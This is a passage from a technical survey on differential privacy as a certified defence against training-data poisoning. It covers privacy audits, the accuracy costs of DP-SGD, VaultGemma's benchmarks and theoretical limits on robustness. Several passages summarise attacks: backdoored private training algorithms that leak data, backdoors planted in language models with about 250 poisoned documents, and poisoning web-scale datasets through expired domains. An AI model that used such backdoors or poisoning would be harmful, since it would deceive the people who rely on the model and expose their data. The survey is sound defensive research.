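Steinke and colleagues added 5,000 canaries to a CIFAR-10 training run. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they got lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At an ε of 8, the canaries reduced accuracy from 78% to 76%.

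These bounds are weaker because all the guesses depend on the same run. The theorem has to allow for a training procedure that usually leaks little but occasionally exposes many records at once, which makes the bounds very sensitive to δ. In an idealised example with Gaussian noise and a true ε of 4.38, the auditor got 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right but could prove only that ε was at least 2.675.

Some leaks are nearly invisible to any audit of this type. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives three examples of procedures with no privacy guarantee. One publishes a single randomly chosen record, so the auditor learns nothing about the rest. Another publishes the whole dataset, but so rarely that one run will probably miss it. The last publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Someone who knows all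 the other bits can work out the missing one, but the auditor doesn't know them and can only guess at random. This kind of interference, in which canaries obscure one another, is the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD.

Recent work has recovered much of the lost precision by assuming more about the procedure. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models how accurate the auditor's most confident guesses should be, and gets tight results for Gaussian noise with and without random sampling. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps each canary's full score instead of turning it into a yes-or-no guess, and fits one bell curve to the scores of included canaries and another to those of excluded canaries. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 training with a proven ε of 8.

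| Audit | Training runs | What the auditor sees | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | 2,000 | Finished models | About 1.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | Every update | 5.8 |
| Steinke and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | Every update | 3.5 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Every update | 6.7 |

Agrawal and colleagues' result holds only if the scores follow bell curves. They show that scores from correct DP-SGD come very close to this under conditions they checked in experiments, but scores from faulty code might not.

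### Why a passed audit is not enough

A certificate needs an upper bound on ε, so none of these lower bounds can replace the proven value. An audit of only the finished models in the running example would probably give a lower bound of zero. Using that zero as ε in the formula of Xie and colleagues, with δ at 0.00001, would give a radius of about 40,000 changed images in a dataset of 50,000.

A failed attack may just mean that the auditor chose the wrong canary. Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 digits before settling on one, and point out that a failure with that digit wouldn't have confirmed the code's privacy. The choice of examples also mattered in tests of VaultGemma. Google sampled about a million pieces of the model's training text and found none that it had memorised. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested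 passages that appear at least five times in a public text collection, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word. This doesn't violate the model's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time, and Diwan and colleagues couldn't check which passages were in the training data. But a poisoner can repeat the same text in many records, and an auditor would learn little about such an attack from tests on text that appears only once.

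A dishonest trainer can defeat any audit that only queries the finished model. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that every private training algorithm has a backdoored version that an auditor can't distinguish from the original through ordinary queries. Anyone who knows the backdoor's secret can make the backdoored version reveal its training data.

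### Proving that the training followed the procedure

Someone who relies on another party's certificate may therefore want proof that the training followed the private procedure. A zero-knowledge proof can convince them that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Confidential-DPproof, a system from 2024, applies this method to DP-SGD. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes it as letting a model's owner prove to an auditor that training had the promised privacy guarantee, while keeping the data and the model secret.

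The proof is very large because it has to cover the arithmetic of every training step. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) explains that Confidential-DPproof therefore needs the two parties to exchange large amounts of data throughout.

Proof times measured for ordinary training give a rough idea of how much computing is needed. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs that take less than a second per batch of 64 for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters, about the size of the ResNet18 in the running example. Training each model in that example takes 20 million views, or 312,500 batches of 64. At one second per batch, the proof for one model would take 87 hours, while training it takes 2.8 hours, and a certificate needs 1,000 models. Proving the clipping and noise would add to that time.

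Simpler models take far less computation to check. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* presents a private training method for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Verifying the method's privacy guarantee takes less computation than training. For n examples and d weights, the checker computes n gradients and d · ⌈log₂ n⌉ random numbers. Training only the last layer of the ResNet18 is a convex problem with 5,130 weights, so checking one model would take 50,000 gradients and about 82,000 random numbers. DP-SGD with the running example's settings would use 400,000 gradients and 16 million random numbers for the same layer. The defender would have to switch to the new method and recalculate the radius from its guarantee.

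Trusted hardware avoids most of the cryptography. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) monitors DP-SGD on untrusted GPUs from a protected area of an ordinary processor. The machine's owner can't tamper with this area, but the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The paper describes the overhead as modest, which makes this the more realistic option for a thousand neural networks.

A trainer who has a valid proof for every run could still cheat by training 2,000 models and presenting the 1,000 that agree most. The trainer therefore also has to commit to the number of runs in advance and prove that the vote counts are correct. No proof of execution can fix a mistake in the mathematics, such as the faulty group-privacy theorem of Liu and colleagues, because code can follow a procedure exactly and still lack the guarantee its designers derived.

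## How much accuracy is lost in practice

Training that follows the private procedure exactly still produces a less accurate model than ordinary training on the same data. This weakens the certificate because the defender gets more wrong answers, and the correct answers win by smaller vote margins, which shrinks the certified radius.

### Where the loss comes from

Clipping changes the direction of training as well as its speed. Suppose a batch contains nine ordinary images whose gradients have length 0.5 and point the same way, and one unusual image whose gradient has length 10 and points the opposite way. Without clipping, the unusual image outweighs the others by 10 to 4.5 and determines the direction of the update. If gradients are clipped to a maximum length of 1, the ordinary images outweigh it by 4.5 to 1, and the update reverses direction. Averaging over more batches doesn't remove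 this bias, because clipping distorts every batch in the same way.

In each step of the running example, each of the ResNet18's 11 million weights receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of three clipping lengths. The combined noise has a length of about 3 × √11,000,000, or roughly 10,000 clipping lengths. The 128 clipped gradients in a batch add up to at most 128 clipping lengths, so the noise is at least about 78 times as long as the signal.

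Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at each step. Over 3,125 steps, gradients that agree add up in full, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, by a factor of 56. In the best case, the accumulated noise ends up about 1.4 times as large as the accumulated signal, and the ratio is worse in practice because real gradients partly cancel. More steps would improve the ratio, but each one also gives a poisoned record another chance to affect the model, so the defender has to stop earlier than someone who cares only about accuracy.

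### Rewards in Atari games

Liu and colleagues measured the loss in two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout. They trained policies on recorded play using DQN, which estimates the average future reward of each action, and C51, which estimates the whole distribution of that reward. The table gives the average reward on clean data, with the average certified radius in brackets, counted in changed transitions.

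| Game and algorithm | No noise | σ = 1 | Highest noise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 (128.1) | 16.0 (160.0) at σ = 3 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 (111.6) | 15.1 (134.5) at σ = 3 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 (3.4) | 268.4 (17.7) at σ = 2 |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 (4.0) | 102.7 (22.0) at σ = 2 |

In Freeway, most of the loss occurs by σ = 1. DQN loses 3.2 points of reward at that level and only 0.9 more by σ = 3. In Breakout, the reward falls by only about 5% at σ = 1, but at σ = 2 it falls by 30% for DQN and 74% for C51. A defender can't assume that the same noise level will cause a similar loss on another task, or even with another algorithm on the same task.

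The C51 result in Breakout also shows a weakness in the measure. The policy loses three quarters of its reward, yet its average radius rises to 22, the highest in that game. These radii certify that poisoning won't change the policy's action, even if the action is bad. A policy that always pressed the same button would get the largest possible radius in every state. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions, but a game needs the separate bound on reward to avoid it.

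The error in the group-privacy theorem hardly matters for these radii, which count transitions, although the radii may still lack a valid proof. Liu and colleagues' alternative calculation, which uses ε and δ, doesn't depend on that theorem but gives much smaller radii. For DQN in Breakout at σ = 2, the average radius from this calculation is 0.18, so it certifies nothing in most states, even though reward falls by 30%.

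They also tested Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, where the reward fell from 96.5 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at σ = 1, 2 and 3. They attacked the σ = 2 policies by reversing the sign of every reward in a fifth of the recorded episodes. The average reward fell to 61.0, well above the certified minimum of 23.2. That minimum is doubtful because a batch of 32 would contain about six altered episodes, and the faulty theorem is badly wrong for that many. They did not report the same attack on policies trained without noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noise preserved more reward under attack than the roughly ten points it lost on clean data.

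### Why more noise can shrink the radius

Tripling the noise in the running example enlarges the radius only if the top probability stays above about 0.66. Below that, the defender gets a smaller radius and a worse classifier.

A simple model shows why this eventually happens. Suppose the margin by which the correct class beats the other varies between training runs along a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The correct class wins with probability p = Φ(m/s), so the two-class radius, Φ⁻¹(p)/μ, is

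m / (s · μ).

More noise lowers μ, but it makes the runs differ more, which raises s. At low noise, most of the variation between runs has other causes, such as the random batches, so extra noise helps on balance. Once the privacy noise causes nearly all the variation, s grows in proportion to σ and the two effects cancel. From then on, extra noise can only hurt, because the models learn less and m shrinks.

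Xie and colleagues found such a peak in each of their datasets. In one experiment, they simulated 200 users who jointly trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and varied the noise. The certificates held against the largest number of malicious users, about four, when ε was near 0.63 for each user. Clean accuracy at that setting was 97%, so little accuracy was lost on this easy task.

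Four users is also close to the maximum their formula allows. With ε at 0.63 and their δ of 0.0029, a classifier with full confidence in the right answer would have a K of about 4.5. Halving ε would raise that maximum to 7.7, but only images with an average confidence above roughly 95% would have a higher K than they did at 0.63.

The best ε was lower on harder data, at about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR and 0.22 for judging whether Twitter posts were positive or negative. The best ε also depends on the size of the attack the defender plans for. On CIFAR, an ε of 0.24 rather than 0.15 gave the highest certified accuracy against two malicious users. Xie and colleagues suggest tuning ε like any other setting, although, as with any tuning, the final certificates then need newly trained models.

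Changing the clipping method can help without changing ε, but none of the four methods that Xie and colleagues compared at equal ε was best everywhere. A fixed limit on the whole update tolerated the largest number of malicious users on digits, while a limit set at the median length of the users' updates did better on CIFAR and Twitter posts. The median reveals a little about the users, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, so the certificates from that method are not strictly proofs.

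Their other kind of certificate, a lower bound on how badly an attack must fail, kept improving as they added noise, with no such peak. A backdoor attack needs the model to learn the trigger, so a model too noisy to learn anything scores very well on this bound. A defender who chose the noise level using only this bound would add far too much noise.

### Scaling laws for private language models

For language models, the loss of accuracy depends on how the developer divides a fixed amount of computing between model size, batch size and number of steps. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* using BERT models, which learn by filling in missing words. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, each at 18 noise levels and once without noise.

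Their main simplification is to describe the noise by a single number, the noise-batch ratio σ/L, which is the noise that remains in each coordinate after dividing by the batch size L. They then modelled the training loss as a function of the model's size, the number of steps and this ratio. For a given size and ratio, the loss after T steps follows

loss = E + A/T^α,

where E, A and α are fitted constants. Privacy accounting supplies the ratio for any choice of ε, dataset size and batch size, so the team could predict the loss for combinations they had never trained. They held the actual batch at 1,024 sequences throughout, and expected this to understate the benefit of larger ones.

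The best private models are much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, and the best ordinary model has about 10 billion. Ordinary language models do well with around 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas the best ratio for ε between 1 and 10 is usually between 1,000 and 100,000. Even for an ε of 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against someone trying to detect a record, the best way to divide the computing is closer to that for an ε of 1 than to ordinary practice.

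Getting this division right saves a lot of computing. In one comparison, a well-configured private model matched the best of three conventional set-ups with a fifth of the computing. It needed less than a hundredth of the computing to match a configuration close to what ordinary scaling laws recommend.

Computing can't buy back all the lost accuracy, however. With 100 million training sequences and an ε of 1, the loss stops improving at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. The reason follows from the formula for μ. Since μ = γ√T/σ and the sampling rate γ is L/N for a dataset of N records,

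σ/L = √T / (N · μ).

Once σ is large enough for this approximation to hold, the ratio does not depend on batch size, because a bigger batch needs proportionally more noise to keep the same guarantee. Only fewer steps, more data or a weaker guarantee will lower the ratio. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10.

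### VaultGemma against ordinary models

Google used these laws, with some refinements, to plan VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters and an ε of at most 2 per sequence. Its final loss was within 1% of the prediction. The technical report, *VaultGemma*, compares the model's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The first column of figures below shows the approximate score from guessing.

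| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, says the model is as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. This overstates its performance on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scores nearly nine points higher. Raw scores also understate the gap to Gemma 3, because guessing gets 25% on four-way multiple-choice questions. After subtracting that 25% from both models' scores, VaultGemma gets 58% of Gemma 3's score on ARC-E and 39% on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA, where guessing doesn't help, it gets 28% of Gemma 3's score.

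Only part of this gap is due to privacy. VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe, so an ordinary model built the same way would probably also trail Gemma 3. Isolating the effect of privacy would require an otherwise identical model trained with the same data, steps and batches but no clipping or noise. Still, the scores are discouraging given how little the certificate would cover. By the formula of Xie and colleagues, it would cover one added or removed sequence with 1,000 unanimous models, and six at most.

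### What wins accuracy back

Starting from a model already trained on public data reduces the accuracy loss most. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ε of 1. They reached about 57% accuracy when training from scratch and about 95% when starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. A pretrained network already responds to edges, textures and shapes, so the noisy training steps only have to adapt it to ten new classes.

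Without using public data, the same team raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8 from 71.7% to 81.4%. Among other changes, they used larger batches, averaged each image's gradient over many altered views, and averaged the weights over the course of training. Averaging over views helps because the gradient from one random crop of a photograph partly reflects the crop, and averaging over many crops reduces that effect.

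ResNet18 normally uses batch normalisation, which rescales each image's internal signals by the average and spread across the whole batch. One image can therefore alter the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that image's influence. The usual substitute is group normalisation, which uses only each image's own signals. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* instead keeps the batch-normalisation layers and freezes their statistics at the values from pretraining, which is not possible for a model trained from scratch. The paper reports that this was significantly more accurate than group normalisation, but does not give the difference. One likely reason is that the pretrained weights had adapted to the original layers.

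Larger batches help most when σ is small. VaultGemma's σ was 0.61, and its average batch of about 518,000 sequences brought the noise-batch ratio down to roughly one in a million. In the running example, σ is already large enough that it would have to grow in proportion to the batch size. Raising the batches from 128 images to 1,280, with the same number of steps and the same radius, would require raising σ from 3 to 30. The noise in the average gradient would stay the same, and training would take ten times as much computing.

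More training data can make a certificate much stronger. Suppose the defender had 500,000 training images instead of 50,000 and kept the batch size, σ and number of steps the same. Each step would be as noisy as before, so accuracy should be at least as good, but any one image would enter a tenth as many batches. The radius at a top probability of 0.9 would rise from 26 to about 268. That is more than the 250 documents that were enough in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues. They also found that attackers need hardly any more poison as the dataset grows. The advantage disappears if the extra images come from the same unguarded source and the attacker controls a fixed share of them.

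### Doubts about public pretraining

Public data can still be harmful to train on. The *VaultGemma* report warns that private fine-tuning can create "a false sense of security", because the original model may already have memorised personal details from its pretraining text, and noise added later doesn't erase them. Posting those details on a website years ago did not mean agreeing to have a model repeat them. This is the main reason Google trained the model privately from the first step, despite the loss of accuracy.

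The objection is at least as serious for a defence against poisoning. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could have gained control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains for $60. The certificate for a fine-tuned classifier does not cover those images, so a defender who pretrains on such a collection recovers accuracy partly by excluding the pretraining data from the proof.

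Some of the measured benefit of pretraining may also be specific to the benchmarks. ImageNet contains many photographs of the animals and vehicles that make up CIFAR-10, and Xie and colleagues started their CIFAR models from a network trained without privacy on CIFAR-100, a closely related dataset. Hospital scans resemble neither ImageNet nor CIFAR images, but there is evidence that pretraining helps with them too. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports results within a few percentage points of the best non-private ones on four datasets, two of them medical.

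A defender with a trusted, curated collection can get most of the benefit with few of these problems. However, someone must have checked the collection's contents, and collections that have been checked tend to be small.

### Who bears the loss

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reports results for models trained to classify faces by gender. The private model was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than in the ordinary model. Underrepresented groups also lost the most accuracy in the paper's other image tasks and in judging the sentiment of text.

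Clipping and noise in DP-SGD both reduce accuracy on groups with few training examples. The model makes larger errors on these groups, which produce longer gradients, and clipping shortens the longest gradients most. The image outweighed 1 to 4.5 in the earlier example could be a poisoned one or a genuine photograph of someone unlike the other people in the data. The added noise then obscures the weak signal that remains from the group.

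For very small groups, the certificate limits what the model can learn, because the proof applies equally to poisoned records and rare ones. In the running example, if models would classify a kind of image correctly 10% of the time without any examples of it, adding ten examples can raise that to at most 21%, and adding 26 to at most 48%. Similarly, for text, the *VaultGemma* announcement says that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can learn one that appears in many. That may be part of why its score on factual questions drops so much.

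Xie and colleagues saw a related effect when they made the data differ more between simulated users. The certificates tolerated fewer malicious users, mainly because the shared model became less accurate. People with unusual data are therefore likely to get both more mistakes and less protection from a certificate, since a prediction that wins the vote by a narrow margin has a small radius or none.

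In Berrada and colleagues' medical experiments, private models fine-tuned from pretrained ones showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than ordinary models. Good pretraining may supply features that a model can't learn from a small group's few records. Because the evidence is mixed, a defender should measure accuracy and certified radii separately for each group that matters.

### The same trade in test-time smoothing

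Certifying predictions against altered test images also lowers accuracy, even though nobody interferes with the training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tested their smoothing method on ImageNet at three noise levels. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly and certified up to each distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinary network of the same design classifies about 76% of images correctly.

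| Noise σ added to the image | Distance 0 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 |

The best noise level depends on the size of the attack, and a defender who prepares for a large attack does worse against a small one. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern for ε. At the highest noise, the classifier loses more than 30 percentage points of accuracy before any attack, and the distance it certifies is still small. Changing only four colour values from one extreme to the other can produce a distance of 2.

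*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats the loss of accuracy as common to certified robustness and private learning in general. The comparison has limits, because test-time noise blurs the image that a trained network must recognise, while DP-SGD disturbs the learning itself. Training the network on noisy images can help it handle test-time noise, as can using a separate model to denoise each image before classification.

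Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) took the second route in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They removed the added noise with a pretrained image generator, passed the result to a strong pretrained classifier, and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a distance of 0.5, compared with 49% in the table. Removing noise from a gradient is harder because the defender doesn't know what the true gradient should look like, and anything learned from the protected data to help estimate it would need privacy protection too.

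## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Clipping and noise are part of one training method, so a better method might lose less accuracy. But any method would lose some, because a certificate limits how far a prediction can depend on a few examples, and sometimes only a few examples are relevant to the prediction.

### A class with 20 examples

Suppose a wildlife classifier is trained on 50,000 photographs, 20 of which show okapis. It correctly labels a new photograph "okapi", and the defender claims a certified radius of 20 for that prediction. This means that training on any dataset within 20 changes of the original would also produce the label "okapi", even if the 20 okapi photographs were removed. A classifier trained without any okapi photographs can't produce that label, so the true radius is at most 19.

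The general proof is just as short. Let S be the k training examples that contain some fact. If the prediction on x has a certified radius of k or more, then

g(D, x) = g(D without S, x).

The right-hand side is the same whatever S contained, so the prediction can't depend on the fact. The proof doesn't use privacy, noise or voting, and it applies to every certificate that covers removals. It assumes that the learner can't get the fact from other examples or from pretraining.

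The same limit applies when attackers can only add examples. Imagine a second clean dataset in which the same 20 photographs are labelled "bongo". Adding 20 copies labelled "bongo" to the first dataset, or 20 labelled "okapi" to the second, gives the same mixture. A learner with a radius of 20 on both datasets would have to give both answers to that mixture. So if a model can learn something true from 20 examples, an attacker can put it in doubt by adding 20 false ones. This may partly explain why extra clean text didn't protect the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so it provides no evidence about what should follow the phrase.

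This limits certified accuracy, but ordinary accuracy can stay as high as before, and the classifier can still get okapis right. If inputs repeated exactly, a learner could return the most common label among an input's copies. An input with 20 correctly labelled copies would get the right answer and a radius of 19, the largest possible. An input with one correctly labelled copy would also get the right answer, but with a radius of 0.

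Differential privacy is stricter than certification requires because it limits each example's influence on every prediction, including those that nobody needs to certify. Private models therefore lose ordinary accuracy on very small groups, and this loss is not needed for certification alone.

### Memorising rare cases

How much this matters depends on what share of the data is made up of rare cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label correctly after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

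If a subpopulation contributes only one of n training examples, the learner can't tell how common it is. It could be an outlier that will never come up again, or it could make up about 1/n of all future inputs, in which case memorising its label is worthwhile. The learner has to memorise both kinds to benefit from the useful ones. Feldman proves that the expected error is at least

best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong),

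where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. The subpopulations' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

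A private model fits very few of them. Without training on an example, it has a 10% chance of guessing its label. At the running example's ε of 0.15, training on it can raise that chance to at most 11.6%, so nearly all of the 7 points are lost. Feldman notes that group privacy extends the same argument to subpopulations with several examples. He also applies it to learners whose predictions can't shift much when any one example changes, a kind of stability that others have proposed as a defence against poisoning.

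The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The rest of the data must not reveal the rare labels.
- The learner must not know in advance which subpopulations are common.
- Learning one example must improve predictions on the rest of its subpopulation.
- A substantial share of the data must come from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n.

Feldman shows that if no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, ignoring examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation barely reduces accuracy. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. The loss of accuracy could also be larger than the theorem suggests, because *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle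 new combinations of their features.

### What privacy costs when nothing is rare

Privacy has a cost even in problems without rare cases. The standard example is estimating the average of d measurements, each with bell-curve noise of standard deviation 1. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, give the number of records needed to reach an error of α as roughly d/α² without privacy, and d/α² + d/(αε) with it, when δ is zero. Turned around, the error with n records is about

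√(d/n) + d/(nε).

The second term is the error that privacy adds. With 100 measurements, 50,000 records and an ε of 0.15, the ordinary error is about 0.045 and privacy adds 0.013. Ten times as much data cuts the ordinary error to about a third and the added error to a tenth. With enough data, privacy adds very little error compared with the ordinary error, but the amount of data needed grows with d and with 1/ε².

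Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) proved in *Private Empirical Risk Minimization* that when training is a convex problem and δ is small, every private method has an extra training loss of at least about √d/(nε) on some datasets, as a share of the loss's full range. This comes to about 1% for the 5,130 weights in the last layer of the ResNet18, and would be 44% for a convex problem with 11 million weights. These figures are only a rough guide, because training a full neural network isn't a convex problem and the extra loss may be much smaller on easier datasets.

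They do suggest why public pretraining helps so much. Pretrained features can reduce the number of weights that must be learned from the private data. They can also make rare labels predictable from other examples, in which case one of Feldman's assumptions no longer holds. For example, a classifier that has learned what an okapi looks like from trusted public images doesn't have to rely only on the 20 private photographs.

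### From privacy to robustness and back

A private method may tolerate far more poisoning than its ε suggests. Suppose it gives a good answer except with probability β, and δ is zero. By group privacy, the chance of a bad answer after k changes is at most

e^(kε) · β.

If a private method has an ε of 0.15 and fails once in a million runs, its chance of failure is still below 1% after 60 changes to the data. If it fails once in ten runs, that chance could pass 50% after 11 changes. Georgiev and Hopkins use this argument to show that private methods with tiny failure probabilities tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the data. However, tolerating 500 changes at this ε requires a failure probability β of around 10⁻³³ or less.

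Some private methods achieve this for the problem of averaging d measurements. The best ones can have a failure probability of about e^(−d) without needing much more data. They then tolerate about d/ε changed records, and their error is about as small as any method could achieve with that much poisoning. So for this problem, the accuracy lost to privacy comes with a corresponding gain in robustness.

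A certificate is hard to obtain because it requires proof that failures are so rare. Even if a thousand models all agree, that can't show that the failure probability is below about 0.7%, and nobody has proved that it is anywhere near as small as e^(−d) for a deep network trained with DP-SGD.

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) prove results in the other direction by turning robust estimators into private ones. For each possible answer, the method counts how many records would have to change for the robust estimator to give roughly that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the count rises. Changing one record changes each count by at most one, so the choice is private. Many records would have to change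 before a robust estimator gave a badly wrong answer, so the method is unlikely to pick one.

Asi and colleagues prove that, when estimating a single number, the best error at privacy level ε matches the best error when an attacker can corrupt about 1/ε records, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In d dimensions, the gap can grow by a factor of d. When averaging d measurements across n records, for example, corrupting 1/ε records adds an error of only about 1/(nε) to the best robust estimator, while privacy adds d/(nε). A defender who only needs to tolerate 1/ε corrupted records could therefore lose much less accuracy by using a robust estimator that isn't private.

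These theorems cover statistical estimates, such as averages and regression coefficients, from well-behaved data, but not deep networks. The general conversion is impractical because finding the counts can require searching through an enormous number of alternative datasets. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for the mean and covariance of data that follows a bell curve.

### What any learner must lose to a targeted attack

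Learning theory provides the most direct evidence that poisoning itself reduces accuracy. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who sees the training data and the test example, then changes a fraction η of the training data to cause an error on that example. They measure the complexity of the allowed classifiers by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that those classifiers can label in every possible combination.

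If some allowed classifier is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension and η is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Chornomaz and colleagues credit this result to *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022). They prove that if no allowed classifier is always right, the best achievable excess error is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With a VC dimension of 10 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the two formulas give about 1% and 10%, ignoring constants. Both are worst cases over all possible data, and for a network with millions of weights they are too large to be informative.

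Coin tosses show where the square root comes from. A learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts the next one by majority. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss can change 100 of the recorded tosses and make the prediction wrong about 98% of the time. Without poisoning, it would be wrong half the time. The learner can do much better by predicting heads with a probability that rises gradually with the share of heads, since changing 1% of the tosses then moves the probability only a little. But if the probability rises too gradually, the learner will do badly on biased coins. The best compromise has an excess error of around √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

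The method that achieves the best rate picks a classifier at random, giving higher probability to those with fewer training errors, much like a standard tool from differential privacy. The randomness of private training is therefore useful here. Voting over many models removes this randomness and brings back the sharp threshold at 50%. For an input like the coin toss, the certificate would correctly give a radius near zero.

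### The dispute over altered test images

Researchers have had a similar argument about attacks on test inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which a robust classifier has to be less accurate. In a numerical version from the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), one strong feature matches the label, +1 or −1, 90% of the time, and each of d weak features has a mean of 10/√d times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

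With 10,000 weak features, each averages only 0.1 in the right direction, but together they identify the label almost perfectly. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.2, which is small compared with the noise, makes each one average 0.1 in the wrong direction. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature, which limits it to 90% accuracy. More data doesn't help, because the attack removes the information from the input itself. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in 18 ImageNet classifiers.

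Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images don't look like this. In the datasets they measured, images from different classes differed by more than twice the size of the usual attacks, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. They attributed the observed loss of accuracy to training methods. Their argument doesn't show how to find that classifier from limited data.

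For poisoning, the relevant distance is the number of examples an attacker has to change, so well-separated images aren't enough. Suppose a simple rule with thousands of supporting examples correctly labels 90% of inputs, and the rest are exceptions of many kinds, with ten examples of each kind. No method can correctly certify the exceptions against ten changes, so certified accuracy at ten changes is at most 90%, as in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues built. The inputs that follow the rule don't have this conflict, and the reply from Yang and colleagues still applies to them. Any accuracy lost on those inputs could be due to the training method.

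### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures a general limit. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately on some input, then no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. Intuitively, once one example in n is poisoned, a typical sample of n examples contains some poison. If an image takes 1,000 clean examples to classify and the defender has 50,000, the limit is about 50. Better features that cut the requirement to 100 would raise the limit to about 500.

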